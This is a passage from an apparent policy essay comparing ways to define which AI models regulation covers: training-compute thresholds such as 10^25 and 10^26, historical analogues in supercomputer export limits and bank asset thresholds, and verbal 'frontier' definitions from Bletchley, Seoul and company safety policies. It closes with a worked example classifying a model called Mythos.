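Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant challenges but misjudged what the thresholds were for. They argued that even a crude proxy can pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators can then use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what a developer must do. American environmental regulators similarly do a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Heim and Koessler also thought regulators would very likely need to update the thresholds as methods, prices and society's defences changed.

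They also argued that a developer that evades a threshold by cutting compute, without changing its method, gets a worse model and so reduces the risk too. A developer that finds a better method can avoid that loss, but they regarded such improvements as ordinary progress and expected them to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk.

Hooker was right about obsolescence, at least for 10^26. That figure was chosen in 2023, when no known model had reached it, and just over three years later a leading developer reported that most of its new models were below it. The efficiency estimates also support her, because a threefold gain each year makes a threshold wrong by a factor of ten in about two years.

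The evidence for her broader doubt about compute is mixed. Comparisons between companies or between years support it: V3 beat GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute, and Grok 4's extra pretraining gave it little advantage. But companies keep paying for larger runs, and OpenAI returned to scaling with Astra after holding back on GPT-5. That makes sense only if more compute still produces a better model when the method stays the same, as Heim and Koessler claimed. Compute is a reasonable guide to which of two models from the same laboratory and year is more capable, but a law has to compare models from every laboratory for as long as it is in force.

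Heim and Koessler also thought post-training was unlikely to let models catch up with others pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 does not contradict this, because GPT-4.5's pretraining probably used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-5's. If Claude models under 10^26 really do compete with Astra at 9 × 10^26, they come close to contradicting it, though better pretraining methods may explain more of their competitiveness than post-training does.

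The idea of using a compute threshold as a first filter has held up well, but it is a weak argument for 10^26, because nobody will test the dangerous models that the filter misses. The 10^25 threshold misses fewer models, but it still misses some capable ones, such as R1.

Their reply also depended on updates that have not happened. The European Commission has debated revising its threshold but has not done so, and the American figure has stayed the same from one law to the next.

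### Moving the threshold

An obvious solution is to lower the threshold as methods improve, but a fixed schedule would be risky because estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ so much. If the threshold had started at 10^26 in 2023, a schedule based on the slowest estimate would have lowered it to 1.7 × 10^25 by now, and one based on the fastest to 7 × 10^23.

Heim and Koessler discuss a more direct version called effective compute, which adjusts a model's training total for the efficiency of its methods. This would be a better guide to capability, but the regulator would have to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and companies guard that information closely. It would also lose the main advantage of counting operations, which is that an engineer can calculate the total before training begins.

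There are also reasons to raise a threshold, some of them familiar from the European debate. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may learn that models above it pose little risk. An agency would have to weigh these reasons against efficiency gains each time. This calls for a yearly review that can raise or lower the figure, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

### Tying it to the leader

Erben and colleagues suggested that Europe set its threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable. A typical past year had about three notable models within a factor of ten of the largest. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, there are 11 such models in 2030, while more than 200 would by then have passed a fixed threshold of 10^26.

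Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run's compute would do little to capture the models that current thresholds miss. A tenth of Astra's compute is 9 × 10^25, almost the same as California's 10^26, which most 2026 Claude models are reportedly below. At the end of 2024, the largest run in Epoch AI's list was probably Gemini 1.0 Ultra at about 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^24 and V3 would have been under it. One company's large, inefficient run would also raise the threshold for everybody else, which could remove a competitor's model from regulation.

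### Adding capability tests

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. The effect depends on how the law joins the conditions. If a model must both exceed a compute threshold and do well on the tests, the tests can only exempt models above the threshold, and R1 would not have been covered whatever its results. If meeting either condition is enough, the tests can bring in a model that the compute threshold missed. The equivalence clause that Californian legislators removed from SB 1047 worked this way, and so does the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25.

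Classifying models by test results is usually criticized because the results come too late, but this is mainly a problem for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. A developer can begin publishing safety reports, accepting outside evaluations and reporting incidents once the model is finished, and developers already run many of these tests. Choosing the tests is a harder problem than timing, because popular benchmarks go out of date within a year or two, and a company that wants to stay out of scope can avoid training its model in the skills they measure.

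Someone also has to know that a small model exists before they can test it. A low compute threshold that triggers only a very light duty would help, and American law already imposes stricter duties at higher levels of compute in another field. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury Department rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in force since January 2025. Investors must notify the department about certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and the rule prohibits some deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

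A law for developers could similarly require a notice and a standard set of test results for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and reserve audits and safety frameworks for those that do worryingly well. DeepSeek would have had to file for both V3 and R1, and a great many other models would also have been covered. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10^23, and 10^24 operations now cost only about $300,000 to $400,000 in chip time. The notice would therefore have to be brief enough for a university laboratory to fill in.

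## Two older numerical thresholds: supercomputer exports and large banks

Compute thresholds for AI are only about three years old, but American law has two older thresholds that also stand in for a danger officials could not measure directly. From the early 1990s, the Commerce Department used a computer's speed to decide whether a company needed a licence to export it, and presidents raised the threshold seven times between 1994 and 2002. In 2010, Congress used assets of more than $50 billion to identify banks whose failure might endanger the financial system, and it did not change that figure for eight years.

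### From 195 to 190,000

Fast computers help governments simulate nuclear explosions, break codes and design aircraft, so the United States restricts sales of them to countries it does not trust. Exporters had to calculate a machine's speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) using an official formula called composite theoretical performance. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), traces the thresholds. In 1992 the Commerce Department required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS.

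From 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Japan and Western Europe could buy freely, while Iran and North Korea could buy practically nothing. The later figures below are for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Ordinary computers near that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Many personal computers were faster by 1997 |
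| February 1994 | 1,500 (500 for most destinations) | A single chip reached 1,300 by 1997 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | In 1997 Commerce expected 2,000-MTOPS laptops within a year |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers | New desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Industry expected four-processor machines of about 24,000 that autumn |
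| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Industry expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clusters of linked ordinary computers had already reached 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Industry expected 32-processor servers of about this speed that year |

The export threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Chip capability doubled roughly every eighteen months, which would explain only a hundredfold rise over the same period. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine, and the end of the Cold War had probably made the US government more willing to allow sales.

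In late 1997 a witness from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, since renamed BIS, told Congress that a limit low enough to cover the computers used in weapons design would also cover machines sold in corner shops, which Taiwan, Korea and China made by the thousand. "We cannot control the uncontrollable," the witness said. By this reasoning the threshold had to stay above whatever anyone could buy elsewhere, so it had to rise with every new generation of chips.

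### What the auditors found

Presidents could raise the licence threshold themselves, but a 1997 law required a president who changed the controls to report to Congress on whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, what military uses the faster machines would have, and how those uses would affect national security. Exporters also had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping machines above a set speed to the third tier. A president who wanted to raise that notification level had to wait 180 days after reporting to Congress, a wait later cut to 60 days.

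Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found in 1998 that the government had not worked out at what speeds particular countries could use such computers for defence purposes other than nuclear weapons. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO counted 22 military uses in the president's latest report, whereas a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold.

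The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest justification. The president's report named ten companies that would soon sell 32-processor servers, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had taken the forecast from the industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the level on the market and on what it thought it could control, rather than on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs.

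Meanwhile, the computing speeds that mattered to weapons designers had not risen. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS machine. In 2001 the agency that runs America's nuclear weapons programme judged that 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese designers fill gaps in China's own programme. A year later, a Chinese buyer could get nineteen times that without a licence. Raising the threshold was still defensible, because a licence requirement achieves little when the buyer can buy from another country. But by then the threshold reflected how much computing power Washington thought it could keep from China, and gave little indication of what China could do with that power.

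Buyers could also link computers that needed no export licence. By 1999 clusters of ordinary computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit Clinton set the following year. Clusters were harder to operate than a manufacturer's supercomputer because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, so the controls still slowed foreign laboratories.

### A new formula in 2006

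By 2001 GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and the think tank CSIS had all called for an end to MTOPS. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls altogether, but he kept them because of the 1997 law. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements.

Commerce replaced the measure in April 2006, after the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate export controls, agreed on a new one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives two main reasons. The old formula counted arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which cheap chips could by then do in bulk for video and sound, and this could double a machine's apparent scientific power. The formula also gave too little credit to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and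 which the Defense and Energy Departments considered more important to security than collections of ordinary processors.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit arithmetic. It multiplies a vector processor's peak speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3, then adds the results. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops" (trillions of operations per second). A machine with no vector processors reached it at a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops, and a machine with only vector processors at about 0.83.

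Officials had considered counting processors, or adding the speed of a machine's memory and internal connections to the measure, but found that every alternative was either hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. So they kept a count of operations and corrected it, much as advocates of effective compute would adjust a training total for the efficiency of a developer's methods.

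Of the four tests, the MTOPS rule did best on legal force. It lasted through three presidents, and the controls continued after the unit changed. Its record on copying was mixed. Several dozen countries shared the formula, but not always the threshold. In 2002 the American threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, while other Wassenaar members stayed at 28,000. Even within Commerce's own rules, one section kept an inconsistent figure of 500 MTOPS because, as Bureau of Industry and Security staff admitted, they had "repeatedly overlooked" it. On coverage, the rule still covered the fastest single machines but missed clusters. It did worst on fit, because officials set the figure by looking at the market.

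### Fifty billion dollars

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, in which the government had rescued several large firms for fear that their collapse would bring down others. Lawyers and economists call that danger systemic risk, a term the EU later used for AI models. The Act required the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, to apply stricter rules to every bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with more than $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold more cash or easily sold assets, write "living wills" explaining how to wind them down, and undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession.

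The Congressional Research Service's 2017 report *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* sets out the case for using size as the threshold. Size is transparent and easy to check, and it correlates, though imperfectly, with complexity and close ties to other banks, which many economists consider the real sources of danger. Naming dangerous firms one by one can lead to lawsuits. Regulators had designated four financial companies that were not banks, and one of them, the insurer MetLife, persuaded a court to throw out its designation.

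These are reasons to draw a line by size, but they would support a line at $40 billion or $100 billion just as well as one at $50 billion. The Congressional Research Service found no natural gap in bank sizes near $50 billion that would justify putting the line there.

International regulators score banks on twelve indicators, including their links to other firms, their complexity and their foreign business. A score above 130 makes a bank globally important. At the end of 2015, Capital One had $334 billion in assets and scored 20, while State Street had $245 billion and scored 148. Deutsche Bank's American trust company had $54 billion and scored 23. Eight of the 34 firms in the comparison scored above 130, and the next highest scored 56. The scores measure importance to the world rather than to the United States, but they suggest that a $50 billion threshold covered many banks that posed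 little danger to the financial system.

Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, came to think the threshold was too low, and so did officials at the Federal Reserve. The Fed could raise it for some requirements, such as living wills, but only Congress could raise it for stress tests and cash requirements.

### The move to $250 billion and the failures of 2023

In 2018 Congress made the stricter rules automatic only for banks with more than $250 billion in assets and removed most of them for banks below $100 billion. On the 2015 figures, the $250 billion threshold alone would have covered twelve of the 34 firms. It would have missed State Street, which the law still covered because it included globally important banks of any size.

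For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the Fed kept the power to apply most of the rules if it found that they would protect financial stability or the bank itself. In 2019 it used this discretion mainly to relax the rules, dropping several requirements for the smaller banks in that range and running their stress tests every two years instead of every year.

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed in the spring of 2023, each with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Supporters of the 2018 law had argued that banks of this size posed less systemic risk. After Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $40 billion in one day, regulators guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature because they feared the run would spread.

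That is strong evidence that the new threshold was too high as a measure of danger, but weaker evidence that the old one would have saved the banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2023) explains that neither Signature nor First Republic had a holding company, so the Dodd-Frank rules had never applied to them at any size. Zions Bank left the regime in 2018 by dissolving its holding company with regulators' permission.

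Silicon Valley Bank did have a holding company, but the Fed's requirements lagged behind its growth. Its assets passed $100 billion in 2020. The Fed moved it into the regulated class in June 2021 and then phased in the requirements, so its first stress test was due in June 2024, more than a year after it collapsed. Even a timely test might have missed the problem, because the bank was losing money on its bonds as interest rates rose, and the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed rates would fall.

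Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair, blamed "internal policy choices" as well as the 2018 law. The Fed could have applied stricter rules to Silicon Valley Bank and chose not to. The European Commission could also fail to use its power to designate AI models below 10^25, since that power is optional too. By the end of 2023, American regulators were proposing new rules for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets, whether or not they had a holding company.

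The $50 billion threshold had strong legal force, since only Congress could change most of it and took eight years to do so. It was also often reused. Congress had written it into one requirement after another, and even the 2018 law raised the threshold for having a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion. It covered all large holding companies, but a bank could escape it by changing its legal form. Its fit was fair, since it captured the largest banks but also many harmless ones.

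### How far the comparison with training compute goes

The export controls are the closer parallel. MTOPS and training compute both count operations as a stand-in for what people can do with a machine, and in both cases engineers found ways to do more with fewer operations. Linking small computers weakened the MTOPS limit in roughly the way distillation weakens a compute threshold, by giving people abilities associated with bigger systems. The old formula also had a flaw similar to one in the European Commission's count. Commerce stopped counting short-format arithmetic because it was easy to perform and inflated the total, while the Commission still counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

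But an export limit, unlike a reporting rule, works only if it keeps something scarce. Once foreign shops sold 7,000-MTOPS computers, refusing to license American ones mostly hurt American companies. If 300 models exceed 10^25, the European Commission can still ask for a safety assessment of each, though this would take staff time. Wide availability was therefore a much better reason to raise the MTOPS limit than it is to raise the 10^25 threshold. The abandoned AI diffusion rule is an exception among compute thresholds for AI models because it was an export control, and it would have faced the same pressure as other countries' models caught up.

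A threshold works better when the quantity is measured well, as bank assets are. Banks report their assets to the Fed regularly, and outside auditors check their accounts. An engineer can also check a computer's theoretical speed from its design specifications. Training compute figures are only the developer's own estimates, and nobody can work them out from the finished model.

A dollar threshold also goes out of date slowly. A bank with $50 billion in assets in 2018 was somewhat smaller, relative to the economy, than one with $50 billion in 2010, but it was still the same kind of bank. Congress could leave its banking threshold unchanged for eight years without serious harm, whereas better algorithms make a compute threshold outdated in one or two.

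The MTOPS threshold may have moved so often because it threatened manufacturers' sales. Each time a new chip crossed it, a manufacturer could point to sales it was about to lose in China. The EU's 10^25 threshold has not moved at all, and a developer that crosses it can still sell its model, so it has less reason to keep pressing for a change. Ease of amendment does not explain the difference, since the Commission can also change its number without a new law. Nobody with influence comparable to the manufacturers' was asking for a lower figure for supercomputer exports or large banks, and every revision to those two thresholds was upward.

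## Frontier AI defined in words

Lawmakers who distrust numerical thresholds can instead describe in words the models that worry them. The British government did this in September 2023 while preparing the first international summit on AI safety, and sixteen companies adopted almost the same description in May 2024.

Verbal definitions of frontier AI are of two main kinds. A danger definition covers models that could cause some named kind of harm, and a relative definition covers models about as good as the best available. Over time, a model can stop meeting the relative definition while still meeting the danger definition, because the release of better models doesn't make it safe.

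### Danger and rank in the 2023 papers

Both kinds of definition were in print before the summit. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and others, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, defined a frontier model as one that was "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, who quote that wording in a footnote, instead defined frontier models by danger, as those that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They chose "could" because they wanted some duties to begin before anyone knew what a model can do.

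They also considered how a regulator might apply a definition based on danger. An expert agency could keep a list of dangerous abilities and revise it as technology and society changed, though they worried that the agency would keep lengthening the list. A legislature could restrain the agency by naming factors to weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm, but they expected these to be very difficult and contentious to estimate.

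Another of their options is to regulate only models likely to outperform the most capable model that testers have shown to be safe. The law would then cover fewer models as regulators cleared more of them. But a smaller model with better training data or a newer method might be more dangerous than a larger one. The regulator would have to know which differences between models matter, and would need information that developers guard closely.

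### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government published its definition on 26 September 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. It defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that are good at many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, although danger was the reason for the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, names two worries, that people could misuse AI for biological attacks or cyberattacks and that they could lose control of advanced systems.

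"Match or exceed" is stricter than Shevlane's "close to", and how strict it is depends on which models count as the most advanced. Suppose the three best models score 80, 84 and 88 on a test and a new model scores 79. Shevlane's wording probably covers the new model, since 79 is close to their average of 84. The British wording excludes it because it scores below all three.

Officials reused the definition in the papers they wrote for the summit. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) calls it "the government's chosen definition". The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* gives the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples at the time, and warns that later frontier systems may use some other technology. Keeping the examples separate from the definition was sensible, since the examples could change while the wording stayed the same.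 No model from October 2023 matches the best models of 2026, so none of them still meets the definition, though nobody has amended it.

On 1 November, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park with slightly different wording. As Pinsent Masons quotes it, the signatories added "relevant specific narrow AI" to the general-purpose models. The British introduction had explained that a few specialized systems may also have dangerous abilities, so the signatories added a danger test to cover systems that the relative definition would miss. The declaration is a political statement and puts no legal duty on any developer.

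The phrase "match or exceed" became law in Europe in the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which was in draft four weeks after the summit. It is not publicly known whether the Act's drafters took the phrase from the British text.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), cover models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call this a minor variation on the Bletchley wording and use it as their own definition, though Anderljung had led the 2023 paper that preferred a definition based on danger.

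The companies dropped the word "today's", a small change that matters because the natural reading is now that a model must match whatever leads at the time. The White House commitments of July 2023 had left this unclear by using the word "current".

Read literally, this definition also means that a company whose best model trails the leaders has promised nothing, because the commitments apply only to frontier models and systems. The signatories included Cohere, Naver and IBM, which few people would have ranked with OpenAI or Google. Cohere and Naver published safety policies anyway, so they seem not to have relied on the literal reading.

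The companies' main duties depend on how dangerous a model is, not on how it compares with other models. Each company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces them. If it cannot reduce them enough, it must not develop or release the model. A company may define its thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. The relative definition selects the models to which these duties apply, much as a compute threshold does in the laws that use one.

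### The companies' own thresholds

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. Ten of them had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. The other six original signatories, including IBM, Mistral and Samsung, are not listed.

The policies that METR reviewed use danger definitions, with thresholds for models that could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, that could copy themselves and keep running without human help, or that could automate AI research. Every policy METR studied for its first edition in August 2024 also had thresholds of this kind, so companies kept the general approach as they revised the details. Two of the four dangers on Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 list, biological weapons and cyberattacks, reappear almost unchanged. Disinformation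 is missing from METR's examples, as it was from Biden's order, and automated AI research is new.

Each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can rewrite them, so two companies could classify the same model differently. Since January 2026, these policies have had some legal force in California, where SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine from a large frontier developer that does not follow its own framework. A company's description of danger is enforceable under that law only if the company meets the statutory thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

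### The British bill that never came

Britain came closest to putting the Seoul commitments as a whole into a statute. In early 2024 the Conservative government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* made a case for binding requirements on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI models", the opening words of the government's Bletchley definition. Labour won the July election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). That month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's planned laws, again referred to "the most powerful" models without defining them.

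Press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said that ministers wanted the bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. Parliament would then have had to adopt the Seoul definition or write a better one. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), people expected a draft bill at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but the government had produced neither by March 2026.

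In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". A ban based on danger is hard to apply because a developer would need to know that a system could do these things before building it. Sobel therefore proposes that the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that someone could use to build such a system. Computing power is an obvious candidate, so a regulator applying the bill might well end up counting operations, even though the bill defines superintelligence by its dangers.

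Private members' bills rarely pass. Before the second reading listed for 13 November, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to pass without government support.

The government has turned to a different law. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that he had offered no new powers, timetable or obligations on developers. Days later the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) criticises the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. On her reading,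 the bill could cover a model and its developer when an energy company or a data centre uses the model, because the developer would then be a critical supplier.

That route needs no definition of frontier AI. A small model in a power company's control room could qualify, and a leading model that no essential service uses might not. The problem of defining "frontier" returns if the government also wants companies to report AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* points out that the success of such a regime would depend partly on what the term covers.

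*We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street on 1 December 2026, announced a cabinet committee on AI, promised to pass the cyber bill and proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It did not mention a frontier AI bill. Nobody in Britain has yet had to decide, with legal consequences, which models match or exceed the best.

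| Wording | What decides whether a model counts | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Danger | Biden's order had a similar list, in force until January 2025 |
| UK government, September 2023 | Rank among the best models | Reused in the summit papers and, with small changes, at Seoul |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Rank, with some narrow AI added | Political statement only |
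| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Rank for coverage, danger for the main duties | Still voluntary |
| Company policies, as of December 2025 | Danger | Partly enforceable in California |
| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | Danger | No government support |

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated the choice between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, analyzed its economics in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, fixes its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves a judge or an official to decide afterwards what it requires in the case at hand.

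Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must investigate the right limit in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because drivers must guess what a court will think and the court must investigate each case. Kaplow concluded that rules make sense for conduct that happens often, since one investigation serves thousands of cases. Standards suit rare and varied conduct, because a lawmaker writing a rule for it might study a situation that never arises.

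On this reasoning 10^26 is a strange rule. It is easy to apply, as a rule should be, but it was also easy to write, because nobody did the investigation that would justify it. Biden's drafters adopted it as a stopgap and left that work to the Commerce Department. The number looks efficient partly because that work still has to be done.

Schuett and colleagues apply the same distinction to the duties of frontier developers. A principle might be that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", while a rule might prescribe a particular testing protocol. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving toward rules as regulators learn more, because specific rules would go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, and developers understand their own safety practices better than the regulator. Their advice depends on frontier developers being able to cope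 with legal uncertainty, which is a reasonable expectation of companies the size of Google or OpenAI.

The assumption is much less reasonable for deciding who counts as a frontier developer. Every developer has to work out whether the law applies to it, while only a few have to work out what "safe and secure" requires of them. If coverage depended on a standard, the makers of hundreds of smaller models would have to pay for advice to learn that they had no duties. Kaplow's point about frequency therefore favors a rule for deciding who is covered and a standard for deciding what they must do.

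### The best case for each

A definition in words can keep covering dangerous models as technology changes. A law that covers any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon applies whether the developer used 10^27 operations or 10^24, distilled the model from a larger one, or relies on heavy computation when the model is used. Developers can't avoid the law by training with less compute, and legislators don't have to amend it when algorithms improve. A definition in words avoids every weakness of training compute as a measure except the difficulty of testing.

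But that argument supports definitions based on danger. A relative definition would cover the leading models even if they were all harmless, and it stops covering a dangerous model once competitors surpass it. The Bletchley and Seoul wording, the best-known definition of frontier AI in words, is relative, so it lacks the main advantage that words have over a number.

A compute threshold lets everyone tell early who is covered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) concedes that tying government scrutiny to particular abilities and risks would be more direct, but objects that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even releasing it, when it may already have caused harm or been stolen. A compute threshold lets a regulator ask for a risk assessment before training starts. It also means that developers below the threshold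 never have to prove that their models are harmless.

Belfield assumed that computing power would keep driving progress, and he admitted that large gains in algorithms would weaken his case. Those gains have come, but his points about timing and certainty still hold because they don't depend on how closely compute tracks danger.

### Classifying Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, only to a restricted group. Mythos shows what a regulator would have to do under each approach.

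Under the Seoul wording, the regulator has to choose which models to compare Mythos with, a date for the comparison and a set of tests, and then decide how close a score must be to count as a match. Mythos might lead on hacking and trail a rival on something else, and the commitments don't explain how to combine the two results. Still, Mythos was among Anthropic's most advanced models, and it would be hard to argue that Anthropic was not then among the leading developers, so Mythos almost certainly meets the definition. A regulator could reach that conclusion in an afternoon from published test results, but would need far longer to classify a middling model.

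The danger definition needs much more evidence. One of Anderljung and colleagues' examples is "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm". A regulator would have to find out:

- how Mythos compares with the tools that attackers already have;
- whether it can turn the flaws it finds into working attacks, or only list them;
- how much damage those attacks could do before software makers fix the flaws.

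The last of these is a question about the world as much as about the model. Anderljung and colleagues noted that automated searches for vulnerabilities could end up helping defenders more than attackers, provided the defenders find and patch the flaws first. Mythos might therefore meet the definition in April and be less clearly dangerous a year later with the same weights. The regulator would also need the model itself, and that isn't guaranteed. Until this autumn, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining such models. My own guess would be that Mythos qualifies, since its developer thought it risky enough to hold back, but

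an official would have to defend that judgment against a company with better information.

For 10^26, the regulator needs one total from Anthropic's records. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic pretrained the model on 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days and then ran reinforcement learning on 10,000 of them for 30 days. At Clark's rate of 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour:

20,000 × 1,440 hours × 2.88 × 10^18 ≈ 8.3 × 10^25

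10,000 × 720 hours × 2.88 × 10^18 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

The total is about 1.04 × 10^26, so California's law would apply. Clark's rate assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. At 38%, the total would be 9.8 × 10^25 and the law would not apply. The regulator must check the number of chips, the hours and the utilisation, and know that the law counts reinforcement learning. An accountant with access to the logs could do this without running the model.

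No actual training-compute total for Mythos appears to be public. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so Mythos could be on either side of the line. GPT-6 Astra, with a reported total of about 9 × 10^26, would be above the line even if that estimate were eight times too high. If Mythos turned out to be below the line, the regulator could classify it quickly, with certainty and correctly under the law, but California would not require a safety report on a model that Anthropic had judged too risky for general release.
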